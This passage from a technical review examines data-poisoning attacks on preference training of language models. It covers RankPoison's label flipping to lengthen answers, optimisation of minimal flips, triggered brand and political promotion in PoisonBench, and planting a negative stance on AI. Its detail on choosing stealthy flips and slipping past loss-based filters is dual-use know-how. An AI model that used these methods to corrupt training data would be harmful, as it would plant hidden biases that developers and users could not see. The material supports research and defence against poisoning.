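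They suggest that more targeted poisoned data might confine mentions to suitable prompts, and leave this to future work. For example, an attacker could write wanted answers only for questions about drinks, and add pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an irrelevant mention of the brand, just as the contrastive pairs discourage the wrong sentiment. Restricting mentions this way would leave fewer odd answers for anyone to notice. It would probably also need more poisoned pairs, judging by the smaller attacks on HH-RLHF, where the reward model learned the name long before the sentiment.

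## Promoting longer answers by flipping labels

RankPoison, an attack by Wang and colleagues, only swaps the labels on 5% of the pairs that train the reward model, so that the longer answer is marked as better. It changes no text and leaves the fine-tuning data alone. Baumgärtner and colleagues assumed a much more capable attacker, who wrote new answers and poisoned two stages of training.

Wang and colleagues targeted length partly because longer answers cost users and providers more, and partly because length has little to do with safety, the subject of their preference data. They wanted to know whether an attacker could make answers longer without compromising the model's safety, since developers would notice if it became much more harmful.

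They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They then trained a reward model on only the harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PPO to tune the policy against this reward model. Flipping 5% of the labels changes about 16,500 of them.

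### Choosing which labels to flip

RankPoison assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset. It selects pairs in three steps.

1. Keep the pairs in which the chosen answer $y_c$ is shorter than the rejected answer $y_r$. Flipping any other pair would reward brevity.
2. Score both answers with a clean reward model $R$ and compute the quality filter score, $|R(x,y_r) - R(x,y_c)|$. Keep the pairs with the lowest scores, up to 25% of the whole dataset.
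3. Compute the length gap, $\text{len}(y_r) - \text{len}(y_c)$, and flip the pairs with the largest gaps, up to 5% of the whole dataset.

The quality filter score measures how much a flip changes the pair's loss. If the clean reward model scores the chosen answer $d$ points above the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ before the flip and $-\log\sigma(-d)$ after it, an increase of exactly $d$. When $d$ is close to zero, the model scores the two answers as about equally harmless, so swapping them does little to distort what the new model learns about harm. In terms of the gradient identity that Yang and colleagues proved, the filter picks pairs that differ little in safety, and the last step picks the ones that differ most in length.

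For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flipped a random 5% of labels, drawn from the pairs that pass the first step. This baseline therefore already targets length, but it doesn't select the pairs that help the attack most or do the least damage.

### What the policy inherited

| | Clean labels | Random flipping | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
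| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Policy's mean answer length | 63 tokens | 74 tokens | 86 tokens |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean policy's | n/a | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Mean score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |

RankPoison made the average answer 36% longer, increasing it from 63 to 86 tokens, and a bill for output tokens would rise by the same percentage. Developers might not notice, because an 86-token answer looks ordinary, unlike constant mentions of Coca Cola, and a developer who has only the poisoned policy has no normal answers to compare it with.

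The 57% for random flipping is a weak result, because two equally verbose policies would each write the longer answer about half the time. The no-effect level may even be a little lower than half. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, random flipping barely changed the mean length (42.5 tokens, compared with 42.3), yet the resulting policy wrote the longer answer on only 42.7% of prompts, probably because of ties. Both policies always picked the most probable next token, so they may well have written identical answers to some prompts.

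The reward model's figure of 50.2% is odder, because it means the poisoned model has no preference for length on the test pairs. Poisoning only removed the clean model's mild preference for shorter answers, yet the policy trained on the poisoned model became much wordier. This may be because the percentage measures how often the longer answer wins but not by how much, while PPO responds to the size of the difference. RankPoison flipped the pairs with the largest length gaps, so it may have added a substantial bonus for much longer answers while hardly affecting pairs of similar length. Wang and colleagues don't report the margins, so this is a guess.

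Other results also suggest that how often a reward model favours longer answers is a poor guide to how verbose its policy will be. Of three reward models trained for one, two and three passes over the poisoned data, the one trained for a single pass favoured longer answers most often but produced the least verbose policy. More passes of PPO against the same reward model made the answers longer and also less harmful.

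The two measures of harm in the table give opposite results. A separate moderation model, BeaverDam-7B, flagged 9.9% of the poisoned policy's answers as harmful, a third more than for the clean policy. But the clean reward model scored the poisoned policy slightly higher, so a developer using a trusted reward model as a check would conclude that the poisoned policy was a little safer. Both measures can be right if most answers improved slightly and a few got worse. Wang and colleagues print the two policies' replies to a request for help with building a bomb. The clean policy refuses in 46 tokens and the poisoned one in 127, mostly by repeating that it is against the law. A safety reward model might well score a longer refusal slightly higher.

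They also asked GPT-4 to compare the helpfulness of the two policies' answers. It rated them equal on 71% of prompts, preferred the poisoned policy on 18% and preferred the clean one on 12%. But they told GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness and level of detail", which gives longer answers an advantage.

The attack worked about as well on LLaMA-13B, where the mean length rose from 68 to 85 tokens and the share of harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 5.4%. On HH-RLHF, the mean length rose from 42 to 55 tokens with no increase in harm. The attack was weaker on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, where answers grew from 55 to 61 tokens. Safety training had largely failed on that model even with clean labels, and 41% of its answers were harmful.

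### The quality filter as camouflage

Leaving out the second step shows how much the filter costs the attacker.

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Policy's mean answer length | 86 tokens | 116 tokens |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean policy's | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| Harmful answers | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Mean score from the clean reward model | 2.69 | 2.10 |

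Without the filter, the attack adds 53 tokens to the average answer instead of 23, so the attacker gives up more than half of the effect to keep the policy's behaviour acceptable. In this dataset, the pairs with the largest length gaps evidently tend to differ in harmfulness as well, so flipping their labels teaches the reward model to prefer more harmful answers as well as longer ones.

An attacker may not have a clean reward model to filter with, so Wang and colleagues tried filtering with BeaverDam-7B's harmfulness scores instead. The resulting answers averaged 91 tokens, and only 8.3% were harmful. That percentage is probably too low, because they also used BeaverDam-7B to measure it. The poisoned reward model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.4%, about as low as with no filter (65.8%).

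The filter also makes the flipped pairs hard to find. As a simple defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, because a wrong label should make a pair hard to fit. This weakened the attack, but it was still effective. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73% to 65% and the mean length from 86 to 77 tokens, while harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

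A short calculation suggests why. If the clean reward model gives two answers the same score, the pair's loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whichever answer is labeled as better. RankPoison preferentially flips such pairs. The clean model also ranks about 30% of unflipped test pairs in the wrong order, and each of these has a loss above 0.69. If training pairs behave similarly, a filter that removes the pairs with the highest losses will mostly discard difficult unflipped ones, including some that carry useful information about harm. No run applied the filter to clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the extra harm comes from the filter itself.

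### How many labels, and where

Wang and colleagues repeated both attacks at poison rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the preference pairs. At 1%, both policies wrote the longer answer on fewer than half of the prompts. RankPoison needed a rate of 3% to produce longer answers. Its effect declined above 5% because the filter in the second step always keeps 25% of the dataset. An attacker who flips 20% therefore has to use four out of every five remaining pairs, which leaves the third step little to choose from. A looser filter would presumably restore the effect but also lead to more harmful answers.

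The failure at 1% of this dataset, about 3,300 labels, best illustrates how contested length is. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1% of SHP, a dataset of almost the same size, with 3,500 pairs, and their reward models then favoured answers naming the entity nine times in ten. The two attacks differ in other ways, such as the models and the use of newly written text, but the toy model predicts a large gap between a rare feature and a contested one.

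The version of RankPoison with a trigger shows the same effect within one dataset. It flipped only pairs whose question contained the word "How", which make up less than a quarter of the data. If the overall rate stayed at 5%, the attack flipped more than one in five of these pairs. The reward model's preference for longer answers rose from 33% to 65% on "How" questions and barely moved on others (from 43.6% to 44.3%). Concentrating the flips on fewer pairs produced a reward model that clearly favours longer answers to "How" questions, whereas spreading them over the whole dataset had not produced a clear preference for length.

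The policy was less precise than the reward model. Its answers to "How" questions became 24% longer, but so did its answers to other questions, by 14%, although the reward model had learned almost no new preference for length on those. Perhaps the policy picked up a general habit of writing more. The share of harmful answers to the other questions rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which is also unexplained. With random flipping, the reward model still came to favour longer answers to "How" questions 59% of the time, but the policy's answers to them grew by only two tokens.

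### Exclamation marks

To test whether the method works for other goals, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers, apparently the share containing at least one, rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The same poison rate made answers a third longer when the flipped labels favoured length.

This is roughly because exclamation marks are rare and differences in length are common, as in the toy model. Exclamation marks must still have been more common in the preference data than in the clean policy's answers, because flipping 5% of all labels towards them requires at least 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer has more of them. The effect of the flips depends on how many differing pairs remain to contradict the flipped ones. Suppose 12% of pairs differ in exclamation marks and the answer with more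 of them wins half of these. Flipping 5% of all labels reverses five out of every six losses, so the answer with more exclamation marks wins 92% of the pairs that differ, and the weight for exclamation marks in the toy model rises from zero to 2.4. The same number of flips moved the weight for length from −0.32 to −0.12. The real share of pairs that differ in exclamation marks is unknown.

Baumgärtner and colleagues never poisoned the reward model alone, but in this experiment the fine-tuning data were clean and the policy still learned the habit. The policy's rate before PPO could have been higher than 1.7%, because that figure comes from a policy already trained with PPO on a clean reward model, which may have discouraged exclamation marks. An exclamation mark also fits at the end of almost any sentence, whereas a mention of a soft drink fits into few answers. The experiment shows that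 poisoning the reward model alone can be enough for a feature that the policy produces easily. Length is such a feature, since some of a policy's answers are always longer than others.

### The fewest flips that would do

RankPoison chooses pairs by rules of thumb. Kusaka and colleagues asked how many flips an attacker would need if they chose the pairs optimally. They start from a reward model with frozen features and trainable weights. There are $N$ pairs and $n$ features. Each column of the matrix $\Phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features for one pair. The list $\theta$ contains the labels, each of which is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer of that pair.

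When training has converged, the weights satisfy

$$\Phi\,\theta = \Phi\,p,$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities that the reward model predicts for the same pairs. The labels therefore affect the weights only through $\Phi\theta$, which is a list of just $n$ numbers. In the toy model, with its single yes/no feature, that one number amounts to a count of wins. Any two sets of labels that give the same $\Phi\theta$ produce the same reward model, however different they look pair by pair.

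An attacker can exploit this. Given the honest labels $\theta_O$ and the labels $\theta_A$ from some existing attack, the cheapest equivalent attack solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta - \theta_O\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\,\theta = \Phi\,\theta_A, \quad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

Minimising the total change in the labels under linear constraints is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. If one measures the change in other ways, the problem is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The solution usually contains fractional labels, which Kusaka and colleagues round to the nearest possible vote.

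If the length gap were the only feature, flipping one pair with a gap of 200 tokens would have the same effect as flipping ten pairs with gaps of 20, so the programme would select the one pair. RankPoison's third step already does roughly this. With thousands of features, the replacement flips must also reproduce the original attack's effect on every other feature, which is possible only if there are many more pairs to choose from than features. On synthetic data, fewer flips were needed once $N$ was more than about five times $n$.

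Kusaka and colleagues then applied the programme to RankPoison's 5% of flips on real datasets and used DPO to train three models on the result: Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, and two sizes of Llama 2. They trained all of each model's weights, although the programme's theory assumes frozen features. The last two columns of the table give the average per-prompt increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels.

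| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Labels flipped after minimising | Length increase, RankPoison at 5% | Length increase, minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
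| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

The more pairs there are per feature, the more flips the attacker saves, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had only 3,820 pairs, some of them held back for testing, so the models had more features than there were training pairs and the attacker saved no flips. The much larger increases on HH-RLHF aren't comparable to the 36% that Wang and colleagues measured, because an average of relative changes gives a lot of weight to prompts that originally had very short answers.

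The optimisation reduces the share of flipped labels modestly, from 5% to between 3.5% and 4.6%, and sometimes weakens the attack. On HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini lost half of the length effect with 30% fewer flips. The comparison also doesn't include plain RankPoison at the lower rate. Since plain RankPoison also loses some of its effect with fewer flips, it is hard to tell how much better the optimised attack is at the same number of flips.

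The theory also gives developers a lower bound on the number of label flips an attack needs. Let $\delta$ be the part of the label changes $\theta_A - \theta_O$ that affects the reward model (their projection onto the row space of $\Phi$). Then the attack needs at least $\|\delta\|_2^2 / \max_i|\delta_i|$ flips. On synthetic data, the actual number was at most three or four times this bound. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, with frozen features, adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given reward model, because the attacker has more constraints to satisfy. This protection may disappear if developers train the features too. In the worst case, the features adapt so that the attacker has only one constraint to satisfy, although Kusaka and colleagues consider this case probably too pessimistic to occur in practice.

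### When no choice of flips is enough

Yang and colleagues treat the same question for their simplified form of DPO. Since each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector $v_i$, an attacker who wants to force a particular policy can compute the gradient of the clean loss at that policy, $g^\dagger$, and look for flips whose shifts cancel it:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{flipped}} v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

If the vectors add up to the required value, the gradient at the target policy is zero and training ends there. Each vector is either in the sum or out of it, and finding the smallest set that works is a sparse approximation problem, which is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time). One of their two algorithms is greedy and at each step flips the pair whose vector best matches the direction of what is left to cancel. The other uses lattice reduction, a technique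 for finding short combinations of vectors, and is practical only for small sets of pairs.

The same picture gives limits on the attacker. No vector is longer than $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength, so cancelling $g^\dagger$ takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. A finer limit takes the directions into account. If the longest vector has length $B$ and no two vectors have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in absolute value, then $K$ flips can move the gradient by at most

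$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}.$$

With $B = 1$ and 100 flips, this bound is 10 if all the vectors are at right angles, 46 if $\mu = 0.2$ and 100 if $\mu = 1$. If the target is farther away than this, no set of $K$ flips can reach it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The formula also shows why RankPoison's selection works. Flips with large length gaps and little else in common all push in the direction of length, so their effects add up, while random flips have larger side effects that point in many different directions.

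The guarantee is probably weak for a real dataset. The value of $\mu$ depends only on the two most similar vectors in the collection, so a single pair of near-duplicates pushes it towards 1, and the limit is then no better than adding up the lengths. This work and that of Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants one exact policy or reward model. An attacker who only wants longer answers would accept any of many policies, and a developer would have to rule out all of them.

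The experiments of Yang and colleagues test the algorithms more than the threat. In one, they secretly picked seven of 50 pairs from SHP, computed the policy that flipping those seven would produce, and checked whether the two algorithms could find the seven. Both did, the greedy one in about a seventh of a millisecond. The policy retrained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But seven out of 50 is a poison rate of 14%, and the target was chosen so that seven flips could reach it. They did not test how few flips would make such a policy wordier.

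### One answer at 0.3%

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 100% success rate with a much smaller share of labels flipped, 0.3%. The experiment used LLaMA-7B and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, so this was about 90 labels. Some of the same researchers worked on RankPoison, and the two figures could easily be mistaken for results of the same kind.

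They measure quite different things. Wu and colleagues tried to promote one particular answer, and they counted the attack as a success if the reward model scored that answer above the others in the data. They chose the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest, which makes the task as hard as possible, and flipped the labels of the pairs whose rejected answer was most similar to it. They attribute the result largely to the dataset, which has a limited range of prompts and answers and many duplicates, so flipping a few dozen labels can cover most of the comparisons that involve the target or its near-copies. This is an extreme case of the rare feature in the toy model. The result also comes from a single training run, because of the amount of computation required.

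The 0.3% figure applies only to the reward model. To test whether a policy would inherit the reward model's preference, Wu and colleagues picked a target answer at random and ran reinforcement learning with higher poison rates. The policy chose the target answer 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% with clean labels. These experiments don't show that flipping 0.3% of labels is enough to affect the policy, but the 93% success rate with 1% flipped is still far higher than RankPoison achieved for length.

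Outside language models, the same methods needed more flipped labels. With 5% of labels flipped, the best attack succeeded about 60% of the time on a simulated hopping robot and nearly half the time on Atari games. On Amazon product reviews, it always succeeded with 5% flipped if the reward model was a neural network, but needed 10% if the model was linear. The toy model and the two theoretical papers all rely on linear reward models, so this is weak evidence that they may overestimate the share of labels an attacker must flip when the reward model is a neural network.

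Wu and colleagues tested three defences on the language model. One removed statistical outliers, another removed the pairs with the highest loss, and the last added noise to the labels during training and corrected for it afterwards. None made much difference to the attack when 0.3% of labels were flipped. The noise-based defence did better on product reviews, where it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% with 10% of labels flipped.

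### Who could flip 5% of the labels

Only 70 annotators labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, so Wu and colleagues point out that four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it, assuming that everyone labels about the same amount. RankPoison would need more access than that, because it picks its 5% from the entire dataset and four annotators see only their own share. If the longer answer loses about 58% of pairs, as the clean reward model's scores suggest, the four could flip about 3.3% of all labels towards length, but only by flipping every such pair they see. They couldn't be selective, so the result would be closer to random flipping at 3% than to RankPoison at 5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that access to the whole dataset is a worst-case assumption and leave partial access to future work.

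Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators and labelling each pair by majority vote. This works very well when honest annotators agree. With three votes per pair and four dishonest annotators out of 70, dishonest annotators cast at least two of the votes on only about 0.9% of pairs. But when honest annotators are evenly split, a majority vote magnifies small biases. Those four annotators raise the probability that a single vote favours the longer answer from 50% to 52.9%, and the majority then favours it 54.3% of the time. RankPoison's quality filter selects pairs in which the two answers are about equally harmless, which probably split honest annotators.

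## Promoting brands and opinions without a separate reward model

Most of the attacks described so far that promote entities or longer answers corrupt a reward model and rely on later training to pass the bias to the policy. With DPO, the poisoned pairs train the policy directly, but the policy can still learn to rank the attacker's answers higher without writing them much more often.

### How a poisoned pair changes the policy

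In DPO, the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable than they were at the start and negative for those it has made less probable. A training step on a preference pair moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\Big].$$

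The part in square brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales this change. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair, clean or poisoned. Once the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by 3, the factor is about 0.05 and the pair has little further influence.

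As in reinforcement learning, a weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) helps the attacker. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, 2025) found that triggered attacks became more effective as $\beta$ fell. They report that poisoning 0.5% of 42,537 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF is enough for such an attack on DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO in earlier work. However, the 0.5% attack requires choosing the pairs that a clean DPO model ranks most confidently. With random pairs, the attack on DPO also needed 4–5%.

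### Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested entity promotion through DPO on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the chosen answer to a prompt from HH-RLHF and asked GPT-4o-mini to revise it slightly to name Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. For example, when a user asks how long it takes to travel from New York to California, the original answer asks whether the user means time or distance, and the poisoned version adds "if you're driving a Tesla". They appended the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and left the rejected answer unchanged.

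For each entity, they poisoned 3% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 4,800. That is more than twice as many as Baumgärtner and colleagues added to the helpfulness part of the same dataset. The entities are rare in the clean data. Tesla, for example, appears in 56 chosen answers and 53 rejected ones, so the poisoned pairs outnumber the clean mentions by more than 40 to one. The poisoned answers are about a third longer than the originals, so the attack also rewards length.

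Before DPO, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on clean chosen answers, so the policy had no poisoned examples to imitate at that stage, unlike the policies in *Best-of-Venom*. But DPO can reinforce mentions of the entity without the policy producing one first, because the preference pairs already contain them.

They measured the results with two scores:

$$\text{attack success} = f^{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealth} = 1 - \big|f^{\text{no trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}\big|.$$

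Here $f$ is the share of 8,552 test prompts for which the model's answer mentions the entity. The first two frequencies come from the poisoned model, with and without the trigger in the prompt, and $f^{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model trained the same way on unpoisoned pairs. Clean models hardly ever mention the entities. The clean version of Meta's Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla in five answers, or 0.06%. Attack success is therefore almost the same as the share of triggered answers that mention the entity.

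The table shows attack success, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Phi-2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
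| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

The same attack at the same poison rate had practically no effect on Yi-1.5-9b but averaged 82 points of success on Qwen-1.5-14b. Model size doesn't explain the spread. The larger Llama 2 model was much less affected than the smaller one, and in the Qwen-2.5 family, average success was 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 and 54 points in order of size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

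Attack success also varied widely between entities, which the averages don't show. Llama-2-7b named Trump and Starbucks in about 95% of triggered answers but Tesla in only 4%. For Tesla, 18 of the 22 models scored below 15 points, and the other four, all Qwen models, scored above 58. Fu and colleagues suggest that success may depend partly on how often clean models already mention an entity. But clean models mention Starbucks even less often than Tesla, and the attack was about twice as successful for Starbucks on average across the 22 models (34 points compared with 16). The toy model explains why a few thousand pairs can outweigh the clean data for any of these names, but not why a model learns to mention one rare name and not another.

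The unaffected models can learn the behaviour. When Fu and colleagues put the poisoned answers in the fine-tuning data instead, average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points on Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 on Llama-3-8b. They didn't try this on Yi-1.5-9b, but they trained it on the poisoned pairs for up to five passes, and its mentions of Tesla and Trump still rose by less than 10 points. Supervised fine-tuning was therefore more reliable than DPO for getting a model to mention a chosen name.

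Where the attack worked, the answers tended to get worse. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers to 100 prompts with the original chosen answers. It judged the clean Qwen-1.5-14b's answers more helpful than the chosen ones 58% of the time, but those of the poisoned versions 26% to 51% of the time, depending on the entity. With 100 prompts, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The attack also doesn't control sentiment, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed only to include a mention. Of the poisoned Llama-3-8b's answers that mentioned Starbucks, a classifier rated 68% positive and 5% negative. Of those that mentioned immigration, it rated 27% positive and 60% neutral.

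### What the trigger does to the scores

Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on two models, using different triggers and the same poison rate. The table gives attack success in percentage points.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
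| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| a colon | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| "..." | 20.6 | 1.9 |

Llama-3-8b named Tesla in nearly every triggered answer when the trigger was "SUDO", but looked fairly resistant to promoting it with the standard trigger. The brand and the poison rate were the same, so the low score with the standard trigger mostly reflects how hard it was for the model to connect that phrase to Tesla. Fu and colleagues observe that phrases unlikely to fit their context make better triggers, probably because ordinary prompts rarely contain them. The ranking of the two models also depends on the trigger, since Qwen-1.5-14b scored lower than Llama-3-8b with "please" and "...".

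A company that wants more mentions in everyday answers would have no use for a trigger. The stealth score is more informative for this purpose than attack success, because the amount by which it falls below 100% is the change in mentions on ordinary prompts. Clean models mention Tesla and Starbucks so rarely that a gap of more than a fraction of a point must mean mentions increased.

| Model and entity | Increase with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
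|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14b, Starbucks | 72.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | 64.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama-2-13b, Starbucks | 25.2 points | 16.2 points |
| Phi-2, immigration | 8.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Yi-1.5-9b, Tesla | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

On ordinary prompts, Llama-2-13b and Phi-2 had the largest average changes, although they ranked 15th and 20th of the 22 models on attack success. On Phi-2, the trigger had very little effect, and most of the increase in mentions of immigration happened without it. A model's attack success therefore does not reliably indicate how prone it is to promotion without the trigger.

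A high stealth score can also hide a large relative increase. Qwen-1.5-14b scored 99.45% for Tesla. The clean model named Tesla in two answers, and the 0.55-point shortfall means the poisoned model did so in about 47 more. That is roughly a 25-fold increase, though the exact ratio means little with only two clean mentions.

These figures come from models trained with the trigger in every poisoned prompt. An attack designed to work without a trigger would leave it out of training, but PoisonBench doesn't test this. Results from Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that attacks without a trigger are much harder, at least when the goal is to make a model harmful. They had to flip 25% of the labels, choosing the most influential pairs, to match the effect of flipping a random 50%. However, the poisoned pairs needed to make a safety-trained model harmful contradict most of the dataset, whereas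 hardly any clean pairs mention Tesla, so promoting a brand without a trigger may well take far fewer pairs.

### Does the effect grow exponentially with the poison rate?

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% of HH-RLHF on three models. They report a log-linear relationship between the poison rate $r$ and the frequency $f$ of the entity. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b, their fitted line is

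$$\log f = 153.99\,r - 7.36,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The equation means that mentions grow exponentially, doubling with every additional 0.45 percentage points of poison.

The intercepts indicate that the logarithm is natural and that $f$ and $r$ are fractions. With these units, the line for Tesla on Llama-3-8b predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, which matches the clean model's five out of 8,552. With base-10 logarithms, it would predict about one mention in 26 million answers. The table uses natural logarithms and compares the fitted lines with the main experiment's results at a 3% poison rate.

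| Model and entity | Fitted, 3% poison | Measured, 3% poison | Fitted, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8b, Tesla | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | 6.5% | 65% | 140% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | 189% | 86% | 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | 71% | 83% | 2,700% |

The lines fit well where the attack had little effect. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b, the prediction is ten times too low, and several other predictions put the share of answers naming the entity above 100%, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% would remove the impossible values. But with the same slope and intercept, it would still predict only about 6% for Tesla on that model, so levelling off doesn't explain that error. The error may arise because the fit didn't include the main 3% run, or because results vary a lot between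 runs.

The plot gives little support for the equation either. Fu and colleagues say they inferred the relationship from the shape of the curves and note that both axes are logarithmic. On such axes, their equation would curve sharply upwards, while a straight line would mean that mentions grow as a power of the poison rate.

They conclude from the fits that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour, but the equation implies nearly the opposite. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 160 pairs, the line for Qwen-1.5-14b rises only from 5.4 to 6.3 mentions of Tesla in 8,552 answers. An exponential curve rises slowly at low rates and steeply at high ones, so if the law held, small attacks would have little effect. The effect would also depend on the share of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned documents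 mattered in pretraining. It seems unsafe to apply the law, or to assume that small attacks have little effect, outside these runs.

### Ranking an answer higher without writing it

The two DPO models mentioned earlier, which learned to rank the attacker's answers higher but mostly didn't write them, came from an attempt to plant an opinion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* mostly concerns supervised fine-tuning, but an appendix describes DPO runs on HH-RLHF with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the prompt was about AI, the chosen answer took a negative stance that the user had not asked for, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the stance. The topic itself was the trigger, so this attack resembles a smear campaign more than an attack that needs a secret word does.

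| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs with the negative answer more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts answered with a negative stance, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness score rose from 58.2 to 76.5 in the same run, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the data was good.

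An invented example shows how a model's ranking of answers can diverge from what it writes. Suppose that before training, a model answers some prompt with a particular negative answer 0.1% of the time and a particular neutral answer 10% of the time. None of its other answers are negative. The model is then trained with the negative answer as the chosen one, the neutral answer as the rejected one, and $\beta$ set to 0.1. This training could lead to either of two outcomes.

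| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer (chosen) | 0.1% | 1% | 60% |
| Neutral answer (rejected) | 10% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| All other answers | 89.9% | 98.99% | 39.4% |
| Chosen relative to rejected | 1/100 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In both outcomes, the negative answer is 100 times as probable as the neutral one, so the model ranks the pair as the attacker wants. The DPO loss is also the same, because it depends only on how the ratio between the two probabilities has changed, even though the model writes the negative answer 1% of the time in outcome A and 60% of the time in outcome B. Supervised fine-tuning would favor B, because its loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen answer alone, which is 4.6 in A and 0.5 in B. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* gives this difference between the two methods as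 a possible reason for the low success rates.

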